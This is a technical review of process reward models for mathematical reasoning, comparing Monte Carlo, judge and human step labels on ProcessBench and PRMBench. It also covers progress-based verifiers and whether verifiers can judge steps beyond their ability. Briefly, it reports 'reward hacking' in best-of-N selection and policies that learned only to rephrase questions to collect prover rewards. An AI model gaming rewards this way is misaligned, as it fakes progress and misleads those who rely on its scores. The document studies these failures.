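*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on ProcessBench, whose 3,400 solutions have human labels for the first error. It used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5-Math. Each completer tried eight times to finish the solution from each step, and the first step from which no attempt succeeded counted as the first error. Each completer also answered the question alone sixteen times, and the paper called the share of correct answers the completer's "self-confidence".

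When a completer places the first error too early, it has rejected at least one correct step. These cases were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved, as the derivation predicts. The stronger Qwen completer's false acceptances, where it placed the first error too late, clustered on questions it usually solved, because it could often correct a mistake and still reach the answer. The Llama completer's false acceptances were spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues show these distributions in graphs but give no overall rate of false rejection.

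A stronger completer should therefore reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. This may be why completer size made little difference when Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels of PRM800K. Across seven Qwen completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, agreement with the human raters ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model (63.1%) agreed less often than the smallest mathematics model (65.5%). They also report large deviations from the human labels regardless of the number of attempts.

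These figures are low. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, so if the test subset has a similar mix, labelling every step correct would match the raters more often than any of the seven completers did. The figures don't separate false rejections from false acceptances, but there is reason to think many of the errors are false acceptances. When Xie and colleagues stopped counting attempts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, agreement rose for every completer, in one case from 61.0% to 71.0%. This change can only turn good labels into bad ones, so it can't have fixed any false rejections. Some of the disagreement may also come from the raters, who had to mark down valid steps they couldn't check quickly.

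Monte Carlo labels were more accurate in *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that include images. It reports an accuracy of 80.1% with a weak completer, 83.4% with a strong one, and up to 95.2% when it keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. The gap between 61% and 83% is too large for a single error rate to describe Monte Carlo labels in general. The rate depends on the questions, the completer and the standard of comparison.

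Low labels are most common on questions that the completer seldom solves, so some researchers adjust for question difficulty. Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the success rate on the question alone. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses the completer's results on the question alone as the cut-off.

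### What PRMs learn from these labels

A PRM could in principle average out the noise in its labels, so errors in the data don't prove that the finished model will reject correct steps. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team at Alibaba. They labeled their 860,000 solutions both with the judge and by Monte Carlo estimation, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. For comparison, they trained two more PRMs, one on PRM800K and one on the published Math-Shepherd data, which also has Monte Carlo labels. The first four columns of numbers give the share of fully correct ProcessBench solutions in which each PRM found no error. The last column gives the share of flawed OlympiadBench solutions in which each PRM located the first error.

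| Training labels | Grade school (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | First errors located, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 91.2% | 71.9% | 41.3% | 54.4% | 12.7% |
| Judge, same solutions | 99.0% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 24.7% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 35.7% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 95.9% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 7.4% |

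On the olympiad problems, the first PRM wrongly found an error in 58.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 2.9% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Both learned from the same questions and solutions, so a narrow range of training solutions cannot explain the difference. The first PRM's rate was only 8.8% on grade-school problems, so it rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder, as one would expect if it had learned to estimate the chance of finishing.

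On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the judge's labels also located about twice as many first errors, so the labels did more than make it lenient. False rejection probably accounts for part of that gap too, because a PRM that rejects a correct step before the real error puts the error in the wrong place. On grade-school problems, however, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels located more errors (62.3% against 44.0%), so there it was partly just stricter. The judge's labels may also have been better partly because the judge was a strong model, with 72 billion parameters.

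The last row is hard to reconcile with the derivation. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd also learned from Monte Carlo labels, but it accepted 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions and missed almost every error. The two Monte Carlo datasets differ in their questions, solutions and completers, so the comparison cannot show why one PRM became so strict and the other so lenient. It does show that Monte Carlo labels do not always lead to false rejection.

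Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of successes needed for a good label, raising the cut-off in steps of one eighth on a set of three million examples. Results got worse as the cut-off rose, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. This may be because a higher cut-off gives more correct steps a bad label. A correct step with a success rate of 30% gets a bad label with probability 0.06 if one success in eight is enough, but 0.81 if four are required. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct after a single success.

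Even that rule did not prevent false rejections. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues used it to label six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 questions, and the resulting PRM accepted only 28.0% of the correct olympiad solutions. A PRM trained on soft labels for the same data accepted 29.2%. The soft labels should have done worse, because they give many correct steps a value below 1, and Zhang and colleagues think noise hid the difference. After they removed solutions on which the completer and a judge disagreed, hard labels did clearly better.

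*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* had already suggested in December 2024 that a weak completer was the reason its PRM helped a stronger policy less than it helped Mistral. The paper said the PRM "might only understand the behavior of the weak model". This was a conjecture, because the researchers did not look for steps that the PRM scored low but the stronger policy could finish.

However, in another test in the same paper, a PRM trained on DeepSeek labels chose among solutions by OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which alone solved 66.2% of the MATH problems. Choosing from four candidates raised this to 69.1%, so labels from a weaker model were still useful. Choosing from 64 raised it only to 70.4%. The paper attributes the small further gain to "reward hacking", a form of false acceptance in which the PRM gave high scores to wrong solutions.

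### Low scores for first steps

*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual mistakes by VisualPRM, a PRM for problems that include images. VisualPRM's labels come from sampled completions. The paper describes a sample of 50 cases, though its table adds up to 57.

| Type of mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted a false description of the image | 20 |
| Rejected a valid first step ("first step bias") | 19 |
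| Accepted wrong subject knowledge | 8 |
| Rejected a valid final step ("final step bias") | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

The rejected first steps mostly restated the problem. A restatement is very unlikely to contain an error, but it doesn't help the completer, so its soft label is roughly the completer's success rate on the whole question, which is low for hard questions. Kuang and colleagues say this is "probably" why the steps were rejected, but they do not report whether the 19 cases came from harder questions than the rest.

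This explanation fits the rejected final steps less well. By the end of a correct solution, the answer is already written down, so the completer should almost always succeed and the label should be close to 1. Kuang and colleagues attribute these rejections to the labels' focus on outcomes, but a weak completer cannot be the cause if it only has to repeat the answer.

An example from Xie and colleagues, subtracting 212 from 2121 in base 3, raises a similar doubt. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores the step that converts 2121 to 70 at 90.8 out of 100, the step that converts 212 to 23 at 40.3, and the subtraction at 67.4. Xie and colleagues attribute the low score to the completer's failures. But after the second conversion only a subtraction and one more conversion remain, so the chance of finishing should have gone up. The second conversion step also seems to contain an error, a 1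 where the last digit should be 2, which could explain the low score by itself.

### Progress as the right target

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that a PRM should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. Developers use PRMs to help a policy find right answers, and a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to one. The researchers measure the chance of success for a "prover", a model that plays the role of the completer but need not be the policy that writes the solution.

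Let Q(t) be the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after step t. The progress that step t makes, which reinforcement learning calls its advantage, is

A(t) = Q(t) − Q(t − 1)

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a beam search that keeps two candidates. The policy's chance of success is 0.60 from one partial solution and 0.30 from another. The best next steps from the first lead to 0.70 and 0.55, and the best next step from the second leads to 0.50. A search that compares only these values keeps both continuations of the first solution, although one of them lowered the chance of success, and discards the step that raised the second solution's chance. Adding each step's progress (the change in the chance of success) to its value gives totals of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70, so the search keeps one continuation of each solution.

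This can protect an unusual approach that starts with a low chance of success. It also removes the penalty for restating a hard question, since a restatement doesn't change the chance of success and so counts as zero progress.

Setlur and colleagues call a PRM that predicts progress a process advantage verifier. In their tests, its score is the policy's own value plus the prover's progress multiplied by a weight. Beam search with this score was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among full solutions, and needed between a fifth and two thirds as much computation. The policies were Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH.

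The method works only if the prover is neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails both before and after a step, so Q is near 0 both times and the difference is too. A very strong prover succeeds both times, even if the step was useless or wrong, because it can ignore or repair the step, so the difference is again near 0. When Setlur and colleagues used the values of strong provers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

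One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let it make K attempts and keep the best one. If one attempt succeeds with probability q and the selection is perfect, K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a good step raises q from 0.10 to 0.20:

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
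| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

This pattern held in experiments with the 2-billion-parameter policy, where a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than a 27-billion-parameter one.

The formula for K attempts also gives the probability that a step gets a hard label of 1. A hard label from eight attempts therefore measures success under a best-of-8 version of the completer. If the completer is already strong, nearly every step gets a 1, including wrong ones.

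A theorem in the paper adds a second condition. It gives a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy, and the bound is proportional to

E[ Var(A_prover) ] + E[ A_prover · A_policy ]

The first term is large when the prover's progress varies a lot among the steps the policy might write. The second is negative when steps that help the policy tend to hurt the prover, as can happen with an unusual method. Suppose the parity remark raises the policy's chance of success to 0.9 but lowers the prover's from 0.5 to 0.2, while a conventional step raises the policy's chance to 0.6 and the prover's from 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights, the parity remark scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the conventional step scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The search would prefer the conventional step, although the policy is more likely to succeed with parity. The policies and provers in the experiments were all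 Gemma models trained on the same problems, so disagreements this large were probably rare.

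## The case that verifiers cannot judge steps beyond their own ability

Varied solutions and accurate labels help a PRM only if the underlying network can follow the mathematics. For example, the solution to the five-number problem cites a uniqueness theorem. A PRM may have been trained on thousands of correctly labelled steps that cite theorems, written by many policies, and still be unable to tell whether this theorem exists.

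The argument that limited ability causes false rejection has four steps:

1. A verifier that can reconstruct why a step holds can judge the step by its content.
2. A verifier that cannot do so must go by surface signs, such as the wording, the kind of calculation and the resemblance to steps whose labels it has learned.
3. Familiar steps carry signs that usually went with correctness in training, and unusual steps lack them.
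4. The verifier therefore rejects valid steps more often when they are beyond its ability. More varied training solutions help only if they teach it the missing mathematics.

The second step has an exact consequence. Let s stand for everything about a step that the verifier can make use of. The most accurate score it can give is the share of correct steps among all steps with the same signs:

score(s) = P(correct | s)

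If a valid step and an invalid one look the same to the verifier, they get the same score, so any cut-off accepts both or rejects both. Suppose four in ten steps that cite a theorem unknown to the verifier are valid, and the verifier scores each of the ten 0.4 to match that rate. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects all ten, while a cut-off of 0.3 accepts the four valid steps along with the six invalid ones.

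The third step of the argument is the weak point. If most steps with a given set of signs are valid, the same calculation gives a high score, and the verifier accepts the bluffs along with the valid steps. Most labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM trained on it should accept a step in which it finds no informative sign. Limited ability makes a verifier err, but whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects steps it cannot follow depends on what it has learned to associate with them.

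### Human raters and the policies they approve

The argument applies to people as well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, warn that human ability limits what AI systems can learn from human demonstrations and judgements. Time also limits what raters can check. PRM800K raters had about thirty seconds per statement. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, label 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems. This took over 500 hours including reviews, or at least 16 minutes per step, even though the annotators had the official solutions.

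To build *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and required them to pass an examination. The annotators only had to find the first error in a solution, not solve the problem. Even so, they hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach, and their work became slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions, while still telling them to check every step. The reference solutions could introduce the bias that Lightman and colleagues had wanted to avoid, and may make raters harsher on unusual methods.

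Three annotators first judged each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions overall. The first three annotators had agreed on 95.9% of the remaining correct solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 80.1% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. For flawed solutions, the figures were 66.7% and 47.8%, partly because annotators also had to agree on where the error was.

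Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may have been beyond their annotators' abilities. The benchmark therefore probably lacks many of the steps that matter most to the ability argument. If PRMs also do worst on such steps, the benchmark's results understate how often they reject correct steps.

A policy trained on raters' approval learns to write solutions the raters can check. Suppose a familiar method gives a correct solution in 60% of attempts and an unusual one in 80%. The raters reject every wrong solution and approve every correct solution by the familiar method, but they can follow only half of the correct solutions by the unusual one. The familiar method is then approved in 60% of attempts and the unusual one in 40%, so training moves the policy towards the familiar method, even though it is right less often.

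*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines the two properties that come apart here. A policy is correct if its answers are always right. It is checkable if there is a verifier that meets two conditions:

- Completeness: the verifier accepts the policy's solution whenever its answer is right.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, including any written to deceive it.

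The definition requires only that some verifier exists, and a verifier that already knew all the answers would meet both conditions. The definition is harder to meet when the choice of verifiers is limited, for example to raters who have thirty seconds per statement. A policy can then be correct without being checkable, and the raters reward only solutions that are both correct and checkable.

### Correct and flawed solutions in ProcessBench

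Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. It contains 400 solutions for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed from easiest to hardest. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. The models place line breaks differently, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide every solution into steps of more uniform size.

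Half of the solutions from each source have the right final answer, but the annotators found errors in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. The benchmark counts a solution as correct only if the annotators found no error in it. An error can be a false statement, or a missing justification that affects the solution's validity.

The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct solutions that the PRM accepted. The second is the percentage of flawed solutions in which it located the first error. These PRMs date from 2024 or earlier, and some later verifiers do much better.

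| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 91.7 / 32.4 | 82.0 / 18.0 | 71.1 / 15.0 | 73.0 / 14.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 99.0 / 33.8 | 72.2 / 21.7 | 43.1 / 8.2 | 45.2 / 9.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 98.4 / 24.2 | 80.0 / 21.4 | 51.0 / 10.1 | 51.9 / 10.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 71.5 / 50.2 | 65.3 / 37.9 | 26.0 / 15.4 | 32.8 / 13.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 82.9 / 61.8 | 69.2 / 43.8 | 31.9 / 17.9 | 41.9 / 14.0 |
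| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 95.3 / 53.1 | 90.1 / 48.0 | 87.3 / 35.7 | 86.3 / 29.8 |

All six PRMs accepted a smaller share of correct solutions to olympiad problems than to grade-school problems, as expected if verifiers cannot judge steps beyond their own ability. The difference was largest for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, which rejected 1.0% of correct solutions on GSM8K and 56.9% on OlympiadBench.

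The benchmark's headline figure hides it. With a for the accuracy on correct solutions and b for the accuracy on flawed ones, the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On OlympiadBench, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B rejected 28.9% of the correct solutions and Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 68.1%, yet their F1 scores are close, at 24.8 and 22.9. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. It stays close to the smaller of the two, which here is the accuracy on flawed solutions. If Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B had accepted every correct solution and found no more errors, its F1 score would have risen only to 26.1.

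Other results in the table are hard to explain by ability. Skywork-PRM-7B and the PRM trained on PRM800K share a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 31.9% of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 87.3% and also located twice as many first errors. A limit of the base model therefore cannot explain why Skywork-PRM-7B rejected so many correct solutions.

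The cut-off was part of the problem. The Skywork PRMs score each step, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. When they chose the best cut-off for OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 48.1% of the correct solutions. It also located slightly more errors (18.9%, up from 17.9%), probably because it flagged fewer correct steps ahead of the real error. In these cases the PRM already ranked the steps well enough and needed only a different cut-off. However, it still rejected the other 51.9% of correct solutions, even with a cut-off fitted to the test data.

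### Longer solutions fail more often

A PRM rejects a whole solution if it flags any one of the steps. If it falsely rejects each correct step with probability f, independently of the others, a correct solution with n steps passes with probability

P(pass) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a PRM wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, a correct solution with 7 steps passes 81% of the time and one with 14 steps passes 65% of the time. Harder problems have longer solutions, so a PRM can accept a smaller share of their correct solutions even if it judges each step just as well.

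The correct solutions in ProcessBench average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. The formula uses these averages to convert each PRM's acceptance rate on GSM8K into a false rejection rate per step. It then predicts how many correct OlympiadBench solutions the PRM would have accepted if that rate had stayed the same.

| PRM | False rejection per step, GSM8K | Predicted acceptance, OlympiadBench | Actual acceptance, OlympiadBench | False rejection per step, OlympiadBench |
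|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 1.7% | 86% | 71% | 3.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 0.2% | 98% | 43% | 9.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.3% | 97% | 51% | 7.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 6.4% | 56% | 26% | 14.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 3.6% | 73% | 32% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.9% | 92% | 87% | 1.5% |

The estimates are rough because solutions vary in length and false rejections may cluster in a few of them. Still, for most of these PRMs, the extra steps explain only a small part of the drop in acceptance rate. The exception is the PRM trained on PRM800K, where they explain about 3 points of an 8-point drop.

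Length also helps to explain why five of the six PRMs in the ProcessBench results accepted more of the correct solutions from Omni-MATH than from OlympiadBench, even though Omni-MATH seems to be harder. Annotators agreed less often on Omni-MATH, and more of its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. But its correct solutions are shorter, at 7.4 steps on average. Per step, the formula gives a higher false rejection rate on Omni-MATH for four of the PRMs and a lower one for the two from Skywork.

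PRMs reject a larger share of correct steps on olympiad problems than on grade-school problems. The olympiad steps may be too difficult for the PRMs to judge, but olympiad solutions also contain more steps unlike those in the training data, which could explain the increase. Telling these explanations apart requires tests that hold difficulty fixed.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

If ability is the limit, verifiers that can solve a problem should be better at judging solutions to it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions and also acted as a generative verifier, giving one verdict on each whole solution. The test covered 2,347 mathematics problems, along with questions on general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. The researchers sampled 64 solutions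 to each problem from each model. They used a model's success rate to measure its ability, and the average rate across all models to measure how easy the problem was.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, while their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no consistent trend. One reason was that the verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a correct solution for disagreeing with its own. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake in the verifier's own answer.

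This finding supports the ability argument's conclusion but changes its second step, because these verifiers relied on their own wrong answers rather than surface signs. PRMs that output only a score don't write answers, so the finding may not apply to them.

Zhou and colleagues also count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contained errors. Some of the apparent false rejections may therefore have been justified, especially on hard problems.

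Across all problems, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. (Accuracy here is the average of its success rates on correct and wrong solutions, so guessing gives 0.5.) The link was strongest on problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, with a correlation above 0.9. On mathematics problems that they solved only 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 after initial gains, and on hard problems of the other two kinds it did not improve. If verifiers cannot judge steps beyond their own ability, greater ability should help most on hard problems. Perhaps none of these verifiers was strong enough to show this.

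If strong policies write steps that a weak verifier cannot follow, the verifier should also reject more of their correct solutions. But Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance rates for correct solutions were mostly above 70% and rose toward 100% as the policy got stronger. Their comparison included only problems that every policy had solved at least once in 64 attempts. That excludes the problems only a strong policy can solve, where steps beyond a weak verifier's ability are most likely.

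Solving and judging can also differ in difficulty. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models generally verify more accurately on tasks they solve more accurately. However, some tasks are unusually easy to verify. A Sudoku puzzle can take very long to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. Part of the five-number problem is also easy to check. A verifier needs only addition to confirm that 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57 give the ten sums, even if it can't produce the argument that no other five numbers do.

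Pandit and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the third step of the argument. They tested verifiers on 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. From the best generative verifier to the worst, the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero, while the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%. This ranking roughly followed the models' mathematical ability. The weaker verifiers accepted almost every step, including those they presumably could not follow.

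ProcessBench shows that weak verifiers can accept almost every solution or reject almost every one. Zheng and colleagues also prompted general language models to find the first error in a solution. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 99.1% of the correct solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted 1.5% of the correct solutions. Llama accepted only 6.2% of the 193 correct solutions on GSM8K, even though it had written 23 of them itself, so an inability to solve the problems is a poor explanation for its verdicts.

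Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers need not be as strong as the policies they check. But a verifier that accepts every step is right about all the correct steps and wrong about the rest, so the share it judges correctly equals the share written correctly. A model needs only a little skill at catching errors to beat that baseline, and the comparison doesn't measure how often it rejects correct steps.

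Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it wrongly rejected steps about twice as often in the other model's solutions. This fits the ability argument, because a model can presumably follow the steps it writes, but it fits the narrow-data explanation equally well, because a model's own steps are also the most familiar to it.

### Evaluators trained on easy problems

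Sun and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that evaluating a solution is easier than writing one, so an evaluator that learns from easy problems may still be useful on hard ones. Using base models of 7 and 34 billion parameters, they trained PRMs and similar evaluators only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels, then tested them on all five.

The evaluators chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting beat majority voting, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. The 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the results of the 34-billion-parameter policy.

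These results show that step labels need not cover hard problems, but not that a verifier can judge steps beyond its own ability. Pre-training includes mathematics above level 3, so the base models may already have been able to follow the harder problems. The easy labels may have taught the evaluators only how to report what they could already judge.

Training a policy against such a PRM helped little on hard problems. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones, a gain of about seven problems out of about 260. Training on easy problems with final-answer rewards and no PRM had already reached 14.1% on the hard problems, so the PRM accounts for about two of those seven.

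Liu and colleagues' claim that a 7-billion-parameter PRM can guide a 72-billion-parameter policy supports a similar reply. On the 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 83.8% alone, 87.2% with majority voting and 91.8% with the best search strategy. Liu and colleagues do not specify the size of the PRM behind the 91.8% figure.

The difference in ability is also much smaller than the difference in size. The 7-billion-parameter PRMs that worked well in the experiments are built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a specialised model that solves 79.8% of the same problems on its own, only 4 points less than the larger policy. Most of the problems were also easy for that policy, which solved 76.2% of them in more than 80% of its attempts, so few steps would be too hard for a verifier to follow.

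Both replies rely on how often the chosen answer is right, which doesn't show what happens to rare valid steps. Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. Ten reach the same wrong answer and score 0.3 each, for a total of 3.0. Five reach the right answer by a familiar method and score 0.8 each, for a total of 4.0. The last reaches the right answer by an unusual method, and the PRM falsely rejects it with a score of 0.1. Weighted voting picks the right answer whether or not the PRM rejects the unusual solution.

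The familiar method may fail on a harder problem. If the other 15 solutions all reach the same wrong answer and score 0.3 each, their total is 4.5. The unusual solution, now the only correct one, would lose to that total even with a perfect score of 1. Best-of-N would choose the unusual solution if it scored above 0.3, but not at 0.1.

Average acceptance rates are no more sensitive. If 5% of correct solutions are unusual, and a PRM accepts 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the unusual ones, it accepts 86% overall. Accepting 90% of the unusual ones too would raise the total only to 90%. A benchmark could detect that difference, but researchers could not attribute it to unusual steps unless someone had labelled the unusual solutions.

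## The case that step verifiers are too lenient, not too strict

Some researchers think PRMs reject too few steps, not too many. If they are right, false rejection is a smaller problem, because a PRM that accepts almost everything also accepts almost every unusual step. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers plant errors in correct solutions and count how many a verifier catches.

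### Planted errors in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found over 92% of the changes suitable.

Of the eight PRMs in the table, ReasonEval-7B accepts 95.5% of the correct steps but rejects only 21.2% of the wrong ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B is the most lenient, since it accepts almost as many correct steps and rejects only 13.0% of the wrong ones.

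| PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 90.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 88.5% | 42.7% |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Average of all 14 PRMs tested | 82.4% | 35.5% |

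On average, the PRMs accept 64.5% of wrong steps and reject 17.6% of correct ones, so the rate of false acceptance is much higher. But the benchmark has roughly 70,000 correct steps and only 13,000 wrong ones. At these average rates, a PRM makes more false rejections (about 12,000) than false acceptances (about 8,400).

The count of false rejections is too high, however, because PRMBench labels some steps correct that come after an error. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error is at about step 8. Around 40% of the steps labelled correct must therefore come after the first labelled error. A low score for such a step can be reasonable, especially from Math-Shepherd, whose training labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

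### True statements labelled as errors

PRMBench may also overstate how lenient verifiers are, because some of the steps it labels as errors are correct. Two of its nine categories concern redundancy and circular reasoning. In one example, a solver converts Italian lire to dollars and then repeats a multiplication to check it. The check is correct, but the benchmark labels it an error because the solution doesn't need it.

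Together, these two categories contain a little over a quarter of the wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B catches only 3.5% of the redundant steps, which is the right behaviour for a PRM that judges correctness alone. Excluding both categories raises the share of wrong steps it catches from 30.6% to about 38%. For ReasonEval-7B, the share rises only from 21% to 22%, so redundancy does not explain its leniency.

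Other categories also include true statements labelled as errors. One problem asks for the product of 1 + cos(π/8), 1 + cos(3π/8), 1 + cos(5π/8) and 1 + cos(7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), then tries the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product. Song and colleagues label everything from this attempt until the last line as wrong. But the formula is true, and the solver applies it correctly for two more lines before making a calculation error. The attempt resembles the exploratory steps that PRM800K's raters could approve.

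ReasonEval-7B scores the formula 79.1 out of 100, which the benchmark counts as a false acceptance. But it scores an earlier step, which correctly rewrites the product using cos(π − a) = −cos a, only 20.5. No error comes before that step, so the low score is a false rejection, even though this PRM is very lenient on average.

### Other correct solutions to the same problems

One category of PRMBench tests whether PRMs accept different correct solutions to the same problem. Song and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write new solutions to PRM800K questions. They removed incorrect and unreasonable ones, which left 165 solutions with an average of 14 steps. The open PRMs average 95.3 on this test. The Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow, Skywork and Qwen PRMs were all trained on solutions from models other than QwQ, so the result is evidence that PRMs do not reject correct steps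 in large numbers just because a new policy wrote them.

The solutions contain no errors, so a verifier that approves everything gets a perfect score. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general language model that the researchers prompted to judge steps, scored 100, but it caught 0.7% of the wrong steps in the category of false statements made with great confidence. Seven of the 14 PRMs beat the human participants, who scored 96.2, although the humans did far better than any PRM on the whole benchmark.

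The figure of 95.3 is also not the share of steps accepted. The benchmark's usual score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. With no wrong steps, the score is presumably the F1 for correct steps alone. If a PRM accepts a share a of the steps, all the steps it accepts are correct, so its precision is 1 and

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

A score of 95.3 then means that the PRM accepts about 91% of the steps. If it rejects the other 9% independently of one another, a 14-step solution has a 27% chance of having no steps rejected. Even if 95.3 is the plain percentage of steps accepted, that chance is about 51%. Rejections probably cluster in certain solutions, so the true chance may be higher.

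The test is even weaker evidence about unusual steps. Nobody selected the solutions for rare methods, and the filter for unreasonable solutions may have removed some of the strangest. If 5% of the steps were unusual, a PRM that rejected all of them and accepted the rest would still score 97.4, higher than the average PRM and the human participants.

### Two sets of results for Skywork-PRM-7B

The paper reports conflicting results for Skywork-PRM-7B. The main table gives it an overall score of 65.1, and a detailed table shows that it accepts 88.5% of correct steps and rejects 42.7% of wrong ones, which fits the general leniency. Another table gives it an overall score of 36.2 and shows that it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps and rejects 79.7% of wrong ones, which would make it an exception.

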